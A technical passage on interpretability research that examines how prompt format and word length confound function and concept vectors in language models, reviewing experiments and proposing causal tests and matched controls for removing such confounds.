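Word length is the best-documented confound in difference vectors. In head-based function vectors, it is the format of the prompts. Researchers usually extract a function vector from prompts that all look alike, for example English word pairs in a fixed template, so the average keeps whatever the format contributes. The simplest description is

v(task, format) = t + f

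where t depends only on the task and f only on the format.

Suppose each function vector is the sum of a task part t and a format part f. If f is much longer than t, the vectors will seem to represent the format instead of the task, even though each one still contains all of t. For example, if f is three times as long as t and all the task and format parts are orthogonal to each other, the vectors for two different tasks in the same format have a cosine similarity of 9/10, while those for the same task in two different formats have a cosine similarity of 1/10.

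Rewording the template has a limited effect on function vectors. They still worked, though less well, on Todd and colleagues' 20 other templates, and Nadaf found that the best vectors lose little accuracy on new templates for the same task. Changing the language or the type of question is a harder test.

### Seven concepts in three formats

In work presented at ICLR 2026, Opiełka and colleagues ran this test on two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). They used seven relational concepts: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each concept appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French prompts and English multiple-choice prompts. They used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 in total.

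The open-ended prompts show five solved examples and then a query. The multiple-choice prompts show three solved examples, each with four lettered options, and the model has to answer with a letter. The wrong options are answers to other questions about the same concept, so the model can't find the right one just by looking for a plural or a French word.

Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads by their average causal effect over all formats, then computed a function vector for each prompt from the top heads. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, vectors for different concepts had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

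Language seems to matter less than question type. In an earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that vectors from open-ended questions grouped by concept across languages, while vectors from multiple-choice questions formed their own group regardless of concept.

The multiple-choice vectors still grouped together when Opiełka and colleagues removed the letters and had the model write out the chosen word. So the grouping is not fully explained by the model answering multiple-choice questions with letters and open-ended ones with words. Multiple-choice questions also require the model to compare options in the prompt instead of recalling a word, so "format" here includes part of what the model has to do as well as how the prompt looks.

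Using more varied prompts to select the heads doesn't solve the problem, because the same heads matter in different formats but their outputs change. In the earlier paper, 89% of the top 100 heads were the same whether they were ranked on antonym prompts in all three formats or on English open-ended prompts alone. In the later paper, three heads were among the top ten for every format, but even their outputs for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between the two types of question.

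### Choosing heads by representational similarity

To find heads whose outputs depend on the concept and not the format, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They then labeled each pair 1 if the two prompts share a concept and 0 otherwise. The head's score is Spearman's rank correlation between the similarities and the labels. It is high if prompts that share a concept tend to produce the most similar outputs.

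The table shows two invented heads and four prompts, one for each combination of concept and question type.

| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Similarity in head X | Similarity in head Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended antonym, multiple-choice antonym | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Open-ended plural, multiple-choice plural | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Open-ended antonym, open-ended plural | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Multiple-choice antonym, multiple-choice plural | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
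| Open-ended antonym, multiple-choice plural | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Open-ended plural, multiple-choice antonym | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Head X scores 0.83, the highest possible value here because the second list has so many ties. Head Y, which groups prompts by question type, scores 0. The real analysis compares about 550,000 pairs per head.

Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and call the result a concept vector. It differs from a function vector only in how the heads are chosen. Activation patching selects heads that change the model's answer, whereas RSA only compares stored outputs, so a head can score highly without affecting the answer.

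The two methods select largely different heads, though in similar layers. In each of the four models, the two top-five lists share no heads. The top-20 lists share four heads in the smaller Qwen model and at most one in the others. Longer lists overlap more. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top-100 lists share 28 heads, while two random lists of that length would share about 10.

Concept vectors are less sensitive to format than function vectors, but it still affects them. In the larger Llama, concept vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.90 for function vectors. In the earlier paper, concept vectors for the same concept had a mean similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. But the researchers found no consistent representation across formats for "previous" and "next", which they tested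 on lists such as weekdays and on positions in a string of symbols.

As with LDA, the selection itself accounts for some of the advantage in these comparisons, since RSA picks the heads that best group these prompts by concept. Injection is a more independent test.

### Injecting function vectors and concept vectors

For this test, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts. Each contains three examples of one concept, two examples of English-to-French translation, and a query. Without intervention, the models tend to translate the query. The researchers added a vector for the first concept and measured how much the probability of that concept's answer rose, averaged over 100 prompts per concept. The ambiguous prompts are open-ended and in English, so only vectors from English open-ended prompts match their format.

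In one prompt, the model has to continue "salty". Without intervention, the larger Llama assigns 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, after injecting an antonym vector.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English open-ended prompts | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
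| French open-ended prompts | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice prompts | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The French function vector therefore made the model give an antonym, but in the wrong language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly promoted the bracket that comes before an answer letter.

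This is a single prompt, but the averages show a similar pattern. When the formats matched, function vectors raised the probability of the right answer more than concept vectors did. When the formats differed, function vectors often lost much of their effect, especially those from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors more often kept theirs. In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts also substantially raised the probability of the French translation, while concept vectors hardly did. Function vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French almost as much, so function vectors seem to contain a general signal for "foreign language".

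The output language depends on the prompt to which a concept vector is applied. When the ambiguous prompts contained Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations, concept vectors extracted from English prompts promoted the Spanish antonym.

Opiełka and colleagues also compared the model's output distributions after injecting vectors from different formats, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was lower for concept vectors in all four models. This is weak evidence by itself, because vectors with no effect would also give a divergence of zero. The gains in the table are better evidence because they are large as well as similar across formats.

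The injection strength may have made the function vectors look worse. The researchers multiplied all vectors by 10 or 15, depending on the model, which amplified the format part along with the task part. They chose the strength and the number of heads based on the average effect across all formats on antonym prompts.

The biggest weakness of concept vectors is that they have almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a model's performance of a task that the prompt already demonstrates, but they can't make the model perform a task without demonstrations. They are therefore much worse than function vectors on zero-shot accuracy, the measure of causal quality used for other vectors, despite their better geometry.

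### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also describe a task instead of demonstrating it, for example "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from such instructions. They used 50 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection and 12 Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

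A larger model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task. For each model and task, the researchers kept the five instructions that worked best and averaged the heads' outputs over 100 prompts. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so to rank the heads they replaced it with uninformative text of similar length and probability: strings of unrelated tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They averaged each head's causal effect over all three and added up the outputs of the top 20 heads.

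Injecting the instruction vectors a third of the way through the model raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Putting the instructions themselves in the prompt raised accuracy more. For example, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B answered 8% of zero-shot queries correctly without help and 85% with one of the five best instructions in the prompt.

When Davidson and colleagues tested vectors from examples on ten-example prompts with shuffled labels, those vectors also raised accuracy, and by a larger amount. Each kind of vector did worse on the test used for the other kind, and the drop was larger for instruction vectors.

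The two kinds of vector mostly use different heads. Their top-20 lists share seven heads in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B and four in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. That is still about ten times the overlap expected by chance, since two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. Davidson and colleagues describe the mechanisms as "partly overlapping".

Across the 12 models, the mean causal effect of the top 20 heads was also two to five times as large for examples as for instructions, which suggests that information from instructions is spread over more heads.

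Davidson and colleagues then built vectors from the heads selected for one kind of prompt, using those heads' average outputs on the other kind. These vectors did worse than the originals, but accuracy usually fell less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples. They take this as a sign that the heads used for instructions also play a minor role in learning from examples, while the heads used for examples matter less for instructions.

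Their causal scores support this less clearly. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, instruction heads have a mean effect of 0.0037 on prompts with examples, and example heads have a mean effect of 0.0019 on prompts with instructions. However, these are 25% and 28% of the usual heads' effects on the same prompts. By that measure, the asymmetry is slightly reversed, as it is to some degree in the other three models for which they report these scores.

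Adding both vectors at the same layer worked better than adding either alone in three of the four main models. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for which the injection layer seems to have been a poor choice. Some of the gain may come from a stronger intervention, because adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well as adding both. This happened less often at each model's best layer. The result suggests that the two vectors contain different information, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from that difference.

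### A common task representation or several mechanisms

These results could mean that the model represents each task the same way in every format, with the format added as a confound. Removing f from the formula at the start of this section would then leave t, the same vector for every format. The results could also mean that the model uses several mechanisms for the same task, and that no single vector underlies them.

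Cosines between raw function vectors can't rule out a common representation, although the vectors' near-orthogonality seems to favour several mechanisms. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared linear representation of a concept should be visible in the cosine similarities, even if the heads also encode the format. But every vector in the toy example contains the same t, and the cosines are still 0.9 within a format and 0.1 between formats, much like those in the larger Llama.

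Patching between formats gives some evidence that a head's outputs on multiple-choice and open-ended prompts share something the model can use. Opiełka and colleagues took a head's average output from intact multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into English open-ended prompts with disrupted examples. The most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average. Patching in the opposite direction had an effect of at most 0.02, perhaps because an open-ended prompt gives the head no information about how to choose between lettered options.

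The same experiment shows that concept vectors are unlikely to be the missing common cause. In all six combinations of formats, the five heads with the largest causal effects included none of the top five concept heads, but between one and four of the usual function vector heads. This overlap was smallest when the target was a multiple-choice prompt, where all effects were tiny.

The strongest case for a common representation comes from models that process both text and images. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested six tasks, such as naming the capital of a country from a picture. They took a task vector from five text examples and used it to overwrite the residual stream while the model processed an image. In Idefics2, the most accurate of their three models, this gave an average accuracy of 51%. Putting the text examples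 in the prompt gave 18%, and putting image examples there gave 43%.

The task vectors from text and images grouped mostly by task. Vectors from instructions worked about as well as those from five examples, and averaging the two kinds improved accuracy by 18% over examples alone. This is better evidence that instructions and examples complement each other than Davidson and colleagues' result from summing the vectors, because averaging doesn't double the strength of the intervention. Some of the improvement could still come from averaging out noise.

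These findings contradict those on function vectors less directly than they might seem to, because Luo and colleagues used the whole residual stream rather than the outputs of a few selected heads. Their text and image examples also shared a question-and-answer template and required the same kind of answer, whereas switching to multiple choice changes how the model has to answer.

Davidson and colleagues' results on training suggest that models identify tasks through more than one mechanism. In the OLMo 2 family, vectors from examples already worked in the base model, but vectors from instructions became much more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. The heads shared by both kinds of prompt looked no more alike after post-training than before. Post-training therefore seems to add another way of identifying the task instead of adapting the existing one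 to instructions. However, Davidson and colleagues note that their methods can't rule out a common representation.

Opiełka and colleagues leave open how concept heads and function heads are related. The concept heads might detect the task and the function heads execute it, or the concept heads might be a backup that the model rarely uses, but they tested neither possibility. If the concept heads detect the task, there could still be a common representation, but at an earlier stage than the function vector.

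A more direct test would compare differences between tasks. If the additive formula is right, f cancels when one subtracts two function vectors from the same format, so

v(antonym, open) − v(plural, open) ≈ v(antonym, choice) − v(plural, choice)

where "choice" stands for multiple choice. This is the parallelogram test from difference vectors, with tasks and formats in place of words. In the toy example, the two sides are equal even though the original vectors are nearly orthogonal. If the differences also turned out to be orthogonal in a real model, that would be much stronger evidence against a common linear representation than the raw cosines are.

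Subtraction of this kind does work for some other vectors. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed vectors for 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception, by taking the difference between the average activations over stories about each side. They presented the stories in five formats, such as a user's message or the model's own reply. In Qwen3 8B, the vectors from any two formats had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.92 to 0.97. The text around the stories is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so its effect largely cancels. But these formats didn't change what the model had to do with a story, so the result may not carry over to multiple-choice questions.

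### Choosing other heads is not projection

It is tempting to think of a concept vector as a function vector without the format, but the two are sums over different heads. If A is the set of heads with the largest causal effects and B the set with the highest RSA scores, then

function vector: v = sum of the outputs of the heads in A

projected function vector: Pv = sum of the same outputs after projection

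concept vector: c = sum of the outputs of the heads in B

where P projects out one or more confounding directions. Projection can only remove parts of what the heads in A put out. Choosing B brings in outputs that were never part of v.

The geometry confirms that projection can't turn one into the other. For any orthogonal projection, (Pv)·v = |Pv|², so the cosine between a vector and what remains of it is

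cos(v, Pv) = |Pv| / |v|

Opiełka and colleagues report that function vectors and concept vectors are orthogonal even when they come from the same prompt format. If Pv pointed in the direction of c, it would therefore be very short. For example, if the cosine between v and c were 0.05, the projection would have to remove 99.75% of v's squared length.

The steadiness of concept vectors therefore doesn't show that projecting out format improves a function vector, nor does their failure on zero-shot prompts show that it would do harm. Testing the projection requires keeping the same heads. One could average the function vectors of many tasks within each format, project the differences between these averages out of a function vector, and inject the result at its best strength. The test should include both prompts that match the original format and prompts that don't, because some of what the projection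 removes, such as a tendency toward one-word answers, may be useful.

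## Checking that a vector carries the intended task

Researchers need a reliable way to tell whether a function vector is good before they can tell whether removing a confound improves it. They commonly check that the model can do the task from examples, that different samples of prompts give nearly the same vector, and that injecting the vector raises accuracy. A vector can pass all these checks and still make the model perform a different task from the intended one.

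### Vectors for shifting months

The clearest example is an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, which researchers described in a 2026 forum post. Each task was to move a month forward by k months, with k from 0 to 11. For k = 3, the examples paired March with June and April with July. The researchers extracted one vector for each k, mainly with Todd and colleagues' method. They repeated this with six sets of months, ranging from all twelve down to only four. Every prompt had the same number of examples, so prompts from the smaller sets repeated months more often.

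The vectors from the small sets mostly made the model name a month next to the queried one, whatever the shift k was. Asked to move May forward by six months, the model would typically answer "April" or "June" instead of "November". Yet the vectors looked good on two other measures. When the researchers extracted each vector twice, from separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, compared with 0.98 for vectors from all twelve months. Injecting the small-set vectors into zero-shot prompts also raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26.

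The accuracy figure doesn't show this because it averages over all twelve shifts. Without a vector, the model repeats the month in the query, which is correct only for k = 0 and gives an accuracy of 1/12, or 0.083. If injection produced the right answer only for k = 0, 1 and 11, accuracy would be 3/12, or 0.25, which is almost exactly the measured value.

They therefore defined a margin that compares the intended task with the suspected wrong one:

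margin = share of correct answers − share of answers next to the queried month

A margin of +1 means the vector always shifts the month by k, and −1 means it always gives a neighbouring month. The margin is averaged over k = 2 to 10 because the other shifts can't separate the two tasks well. For k = 1 and k = 11, the correct answer is a neighbouring month, and for k = 0 it is too close to one. The table also shows how well the model did the hardest shift from examples alone.

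| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy from examples, hardest shift | Average margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The model did better with examples from the small sets than with prompts that had all twelve months, and it could apply the shift to months that the examples didn't contain. Checking only whether the model can do the task would therefore have favoured the prompts that gave the worst vectors.

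Unfamiliar months don't explain the failure either. The margin for the September-to-December vectors was exactly −1 when the queries used only those four months. None of the 672 combinations of vector, layer and strength tested gave a positive margin.

They blame the small number of distinct months in each prompt. They think repeated examples don't fully specify the task, and that "next month" and "previous month" are the closest familiar alternatives. This can't be the whole explanation, because one pair such as March and June is enough to determine k, and the model did infer k. Some of the information about k may reach the answer through a route that the selected heads' averaged outputs don't capture.

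### Similar vectors and chance baselines

The vectors for different shifts also shared a large component, which made up 80–95% of them. The number of months changed this component only slightly. Like the offset that mean-centring removes, such a component gives even the vectors for different shifts a high cosine similarity. It would also give two extractions of the same vector a high cosine similarity if the rest of each extraction were noise. A high split-half cosine is therefore weak evidence about the part that distinguishes one task from another.

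The small part of each vector that is specific to its shift was at least reproducible in this experiment. The vectors for different shifts were 9 to 16 times as far apart as two extractions of the same vector. Subtracting the average of the twelve vectors would remove the shared component and make the shifts look much more distinct, but we would still have to inject what remains to find out whether it makes the model count k months.

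The researchers also tested whether the vectors form a circle, as the representations of the months themselves do. They estimated how strong such a pattern would be by chance in two ways, using 300 sets of random vectors and shuffling which value of k belonged to which real vector. The resulting thresholds were similar in most tests, but the one from random vectors was about 150 times too low in two tests and 100 times too high in another. Shuffling keeps the large component that the real vectors share and random vectors lack, which is another reason to use shuffled labels as the baseline for a clean-up method.

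The experiment covers one model and one family of tasks, and it has not been peer reviewed. It also effectively tests only one extraction method, because task vectors from the residual stream failed on the middle shifts even with all twelve months. Country-to-capital prompts rarely repeat a country, so they may not have this problem. The margin is useful for any task, though. For example, a country-to-capital vector might actually make the model name a country's largest city. In France and Japan the capital is also the largest city, so the margin should count only countries where the two differ, such as Australia, Canada and Turkey.

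### Reading a vector as words

Another way to check a vector is to read it with the logit lens, which treats a vector h from anywhere in the model as if it were the final residual stream. The full calculation includes the normalisation that the model applies before the unembedding matrix W:

scores = W · norm(h) + bias

The lens can decode either a function vector or the residual stream at an intermediate layer. When applied to the residual stream, it shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

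Nadaf, whose study is in the ICML 2026 listings, did both for 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He computed each function vector from the residual stream instead of summing head outputs. He averaged the stream over 15 prompts with five examples each and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples.

A meaningless list of top tokens is no reason to reject a vector. Some vectors with over 90% accuracy, such as those for plurals and the past tense, promoted incoherent tokens, including "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average across tasks, correct answers made up 0.3% to 3.5% of the vectors' top 50 tokens, depending on the model.

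There is weaker evidence that injection works where the lens doesn't show the answer in the residual stream. Nadaf counted 10 such cases among 72 combinations of model and task, and only 3 where the lens showed the answer but injection failed. The most striking is country to capital in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where injection reached 88% accuracy while the answer was among the lens's top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of queries. But the 88% comes from the best of eight templates, and the average was 66.5%. Nadaf also applied the lens to runs without injection, in which the model rarely gave the capital anyway.

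Nadaf's scoring may explain more of the gap. When he applied the lens after injection, it still found the capital for at most 7.8% of queries. At the last layer, the lens performs the same calculation as the model's output step, so it should show the next token. But the lens covers only that token, while Nadaf counted an answer as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five. The scoring is even more lenient for the task of giving a word's first letter. A vector that makes the model just repeat the word could pass, because the word contains that letter.

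Nadaf also trained small neural networks to predict the answer from the residual stream. When the answer was an object's colour, it was among a network's top ten predictions 82–88% of the time. Networks trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because there are so few common colours that ten predictions cover most of them. Without this control, the result would have looked like evidence that the model had already computed the object's colour.

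### Cosine similarity and transfer

If cosine similarity measured how well a vector carries its task, similar vectors should work in each other's prompts. Nadaf tested this by extracting a vector from each of a task's eight templates and injecting it into prompts that used the other seven. That gives 56 ordered pairs of templates per task, or 4,032 over all tasks and models. The test is fairly easy to pass because the prompts name the task, as in "The capital of Austria is".

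The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variance in transfer accuracy, depending on the model. Adding the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. Two vectors for the same task can be very similar without transferring well, or quite different and still transfer.

An earlier study of his, on three tasks, had found a correlation of −0.57, which would suggest that more similar vectors transfer worse. But two of those tasks barely worked, and pooling easy and hard tasks can create a correlation that doesn't exist within either. Suppose that for an easy task, three pairs of templates have cosines of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and transfer accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. For a hard task, the cosines are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 and the accuracies are 5%, 10% and 15%. Accuracy rises with the cosine within each task, but the correlation across all six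 pairs is −0.77. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. The instruction-tuned Mistral model shows a mild version, with a pooled correlation of −0.19 and an average correlation within tasks of +0.14.

Studies of confound removal can make the same mistake. If a method raises cosines mainly in relations that the model already handles well, cosines and accuracy will correlate across relations even if the method never improves a vector. These studies should compare raw and cleaned vectors for the same relation.

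### When aligned differences do predict success

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) found that vectors meant to change a chat model's behavior worked more reliably for datasets in which the individual activation differences were better aligned. Each vector was the average of these differences, much like the average of a relation's difference vectors. The study used 36 datasets and injected the vectors into Llama 2 7B Chat.

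Braun's explanation is that the differences line up when a single direction closely approximates how the model represents the behaviour. If so, low alignment before any clean-up is a useful warning sign, but raising the alignment afterwards won't necessarily help. For example, projecting the differences onto any single direction makes every cosine either 1 or −1 without changing the model. Alignment is also a much less useful measure of quality when the clean-up method selects for it, as LDA does.

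Other comparisons found little connection between direction and effect. In Braun's experiments, seven types of prompt gave vectors with different directions but similar performance. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that test cases with similar difference vectors did not need similar injection strengths (correlation −0.03).

One reason may be that most directions have little effect on a model's output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 86% to 94% of a random direction typically lies in a subspace that, to a first approximation, has no effect on the output. It also reports that a steering vector's effect, as scored by a classifier, barely changed when an orthogonal vector of similar length was added to it. A confound could therefore make up much of a vector's length and distort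 its geometry while barely changing its effect.

A small component can also make a vector much less effective. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) removed the directions to which the output was most sensitive. These accounted for 1–5% of the vectors' squared length, so the cosine between the original and cleaned vectors stayed above 0.97, but the cleaned vectors did better in all 25 tests with open-ended text. Azizi and colleagues chose these directions for their effect on the output, not because they encode something irrelevant, so they aren't confounds in the sense used here. Still, the result shows that a raw and a cleaned vector can have different effects even when the cosine between them is near 1.

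A tighter cluster or a higher cosine therefore doesn't establish that a function vector has improved. A rise in average accuracy is better evidence, but the month experiment shows that the rise can come from the wrong task.

### A causal test for removing word length

These studies suggest how to test a removal method properly. The country-to-capital task, with word length as the confound, is a good first case because a program can measure word length and check the answers.

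The check starts with dividing the countries into three groups: one for extracting the vector and fitting the removal method, one for choosing the layer and injection strength, and one for the final test. The groups should not overlap, because a supervised method such as LDA can separate even noise on the pairs used to fit it. With 50 test countries and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about 14 percentage points on either side. Rotating the groups so that each country is tested once would help, as would comparing the raw and cleaned vectors on the same queries.

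The next step is to vary word length independently of the relation. A skewed vector could come from countries whose capitals have much shorter names, such as Switzerland and Bern or Azerbaijan and Baku. A balanced vector could come from the same number of pairs, chosen so that the changes in length cancel. If length interferes with the task, the skewed vector should do worse than the balanced one, especially on countries whose capitals have longer names, such as Kenya and Nairobi. The balanced vector then serves as a target for the skewed vector after cleaning. A similar test is possible for plurals if the set includes irregular nouns, since "foot" and "feet" have the same length, "mice" is shorter than "mouse", and "children" is three letters longer than "child".

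The next step is to orthogonalize the length directions if there are several, project them out of the vector, and inject the result. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) does this separately at each layer, because the same feature can point in different directions at different layers. Researchers should give the raw and cleaned vectors equal norms, search the same layers and strengths for both, and report accuracy at every strength.

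### Controls for the projection

The usual control removes the same number of random directions, but this is a very weak test because removing k random directions from a d-dimensional vector takes away only about k/d of its squared length. For ten directions in Gemma 2 2B, that is 0.4%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own random control, which removed much less than the projection it was meant to match and relied on a single random draw.

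A better control removes just as much of the vector. Let v be the raw vector scaled to length 1, u the length direction (also a unit vector), and c their cosine similarity. Now draw a random unit vector w orthogonal to v and set

u′ = cv + √(1 − c²) w

The new direction u′ has the same cosine with v as u does, so projecting it out removes the same share of v. If the cosine c is 0.6, either projection removes 36% of the squared norm and leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.8. The only difference is that u comes from word length, whereas u′ is random apart from its cosine with v. If removing the word-length direction helps, v with u projected out should perform better than v with u′ projected out does on average over many draws of u′.

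Researchers should also inject a vector for another relation, such as the plural, at the same layer and strength. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used a similar test to study biases in language models that grade text. A vector for the wrong bias changed the grades 2.8 to 4.5 times as much as a random vector did, but less than half as much as the vector for the right bias. A larger effect than a random vector's is therefore not enough to show that the effect is specific to the intended task.

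### Wrong tasks and side effects

The final test should report accuracy and the margin between the correct answer and each likely wrong one. For capitals, the likely wrong answers include the country's largest city, a famous capital such as Paris, and the country's own name. In the length experiment, it is also useful to record the length of the wrong answers, because if the skewed vector produces names that are too short and the cleaned one doesn't, that is direct evidence about the confound.

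For open-ended tasks, which have no fixed list of wrong answers, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) has a language model compare outputs with and without injection and name the most prominent concept that the vector added. The paper then measures how similar these concepts are across instructions. The named concept also has to match the intended one, because consistency isn't enough, as the very consistent September-to-December vectors show.

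One should also measure how each vector affects other behaviour, such as the model's predictions on ordinary text, its accuracy on other relations, and its ability to place line breaks. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) increased one concept at a time and used trained classifiers to measure changes in the others. In the small model Pythia-70M, each intervention had its intended effect but also noticeably changed unrelated concepts. Removing confounding directions is still worthwhile if the cleaned vector is as accurate as the raw one but has fewer side effects.

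The table gives the likeliest explanation for different results with the skewed vector.

| Result on unseen countries | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The cleaned vector beats the raw vector and the matched controls, and comes close to the balanced vector | Length interfered with the task, and the method removed it |
| Raw, cleaned and balanced vectors do equally well | The vector may contain length, but length has little effect on the task |
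| The cleaned vector and the matched controls beat the raw vector by similar amounts | The gain isn't specific to length |
| The cleaned vector does worse than the raw one | The method removed something that the task needs |

Computing the cosines before and after removal as well would show, for each relation, whether better geometry and better accuracy occur together.

### The closest existing experiment

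No published study appears to have run this test on function vectors and word length. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, where they deliberately added a confound to vectors that make a model bring a given concept into its answers. For each of ten concepts, they built one vector from prompts on a natural mix of topics and another from the same number of prompts, about 90% of them on similar topics. A language model then rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

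| Vector | Score |
|---|---|
| Natural mix of topics, no projection | 0.565 |
| Skewed topics, no projection | 0.306 |
| Skewed topics, topic direction projected out | 0.583 |
| Skewed topics, Xenos and colleagues' own method | 0.543 |

The skew cut the score by 46%, and projecting out the known topic direction restored it completely. This is good evidence that a confounding direction can weaken a vector's causal effect and that removing the direction can restore it. Xenos and colleagues scale their vectors to length 1 and, in their main experiments, search the same range of injection strengths for every method. If they did so here too, a difference in injection strength is unlikely to explain the gain.

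Their own method needs labels for the concepts but not for the topics. Let S be the average of xxᵀ over a concept's activations x, after subtracting the mean over all concepts. The method computes

A = S(target) − r · average S(other concepts)

where r is a weight, and keeps the directions along which A is largest. These are directions in which the target's activations are large and those of the other concepts are small. The method projects the concept's vector onto them. It resembles LDA, but it finds a separate set of directions for each concept. It removes a confound only if the other concepts share it, so a change in length that is peculiar to one relation could survive.

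The planted confound was also extreme. The skewed vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. Word length may account for much less of a typical function vector. The experiment also doesn't test the removal of random directions that account for as much of the vector.

Xu's analogy vectors come from more ordinary data, but the main results on 300 held-out prompts use only the cleaned vector. These results show that a cleaned vector can work on new prompts, but not that it works better on them than the raw vector does.
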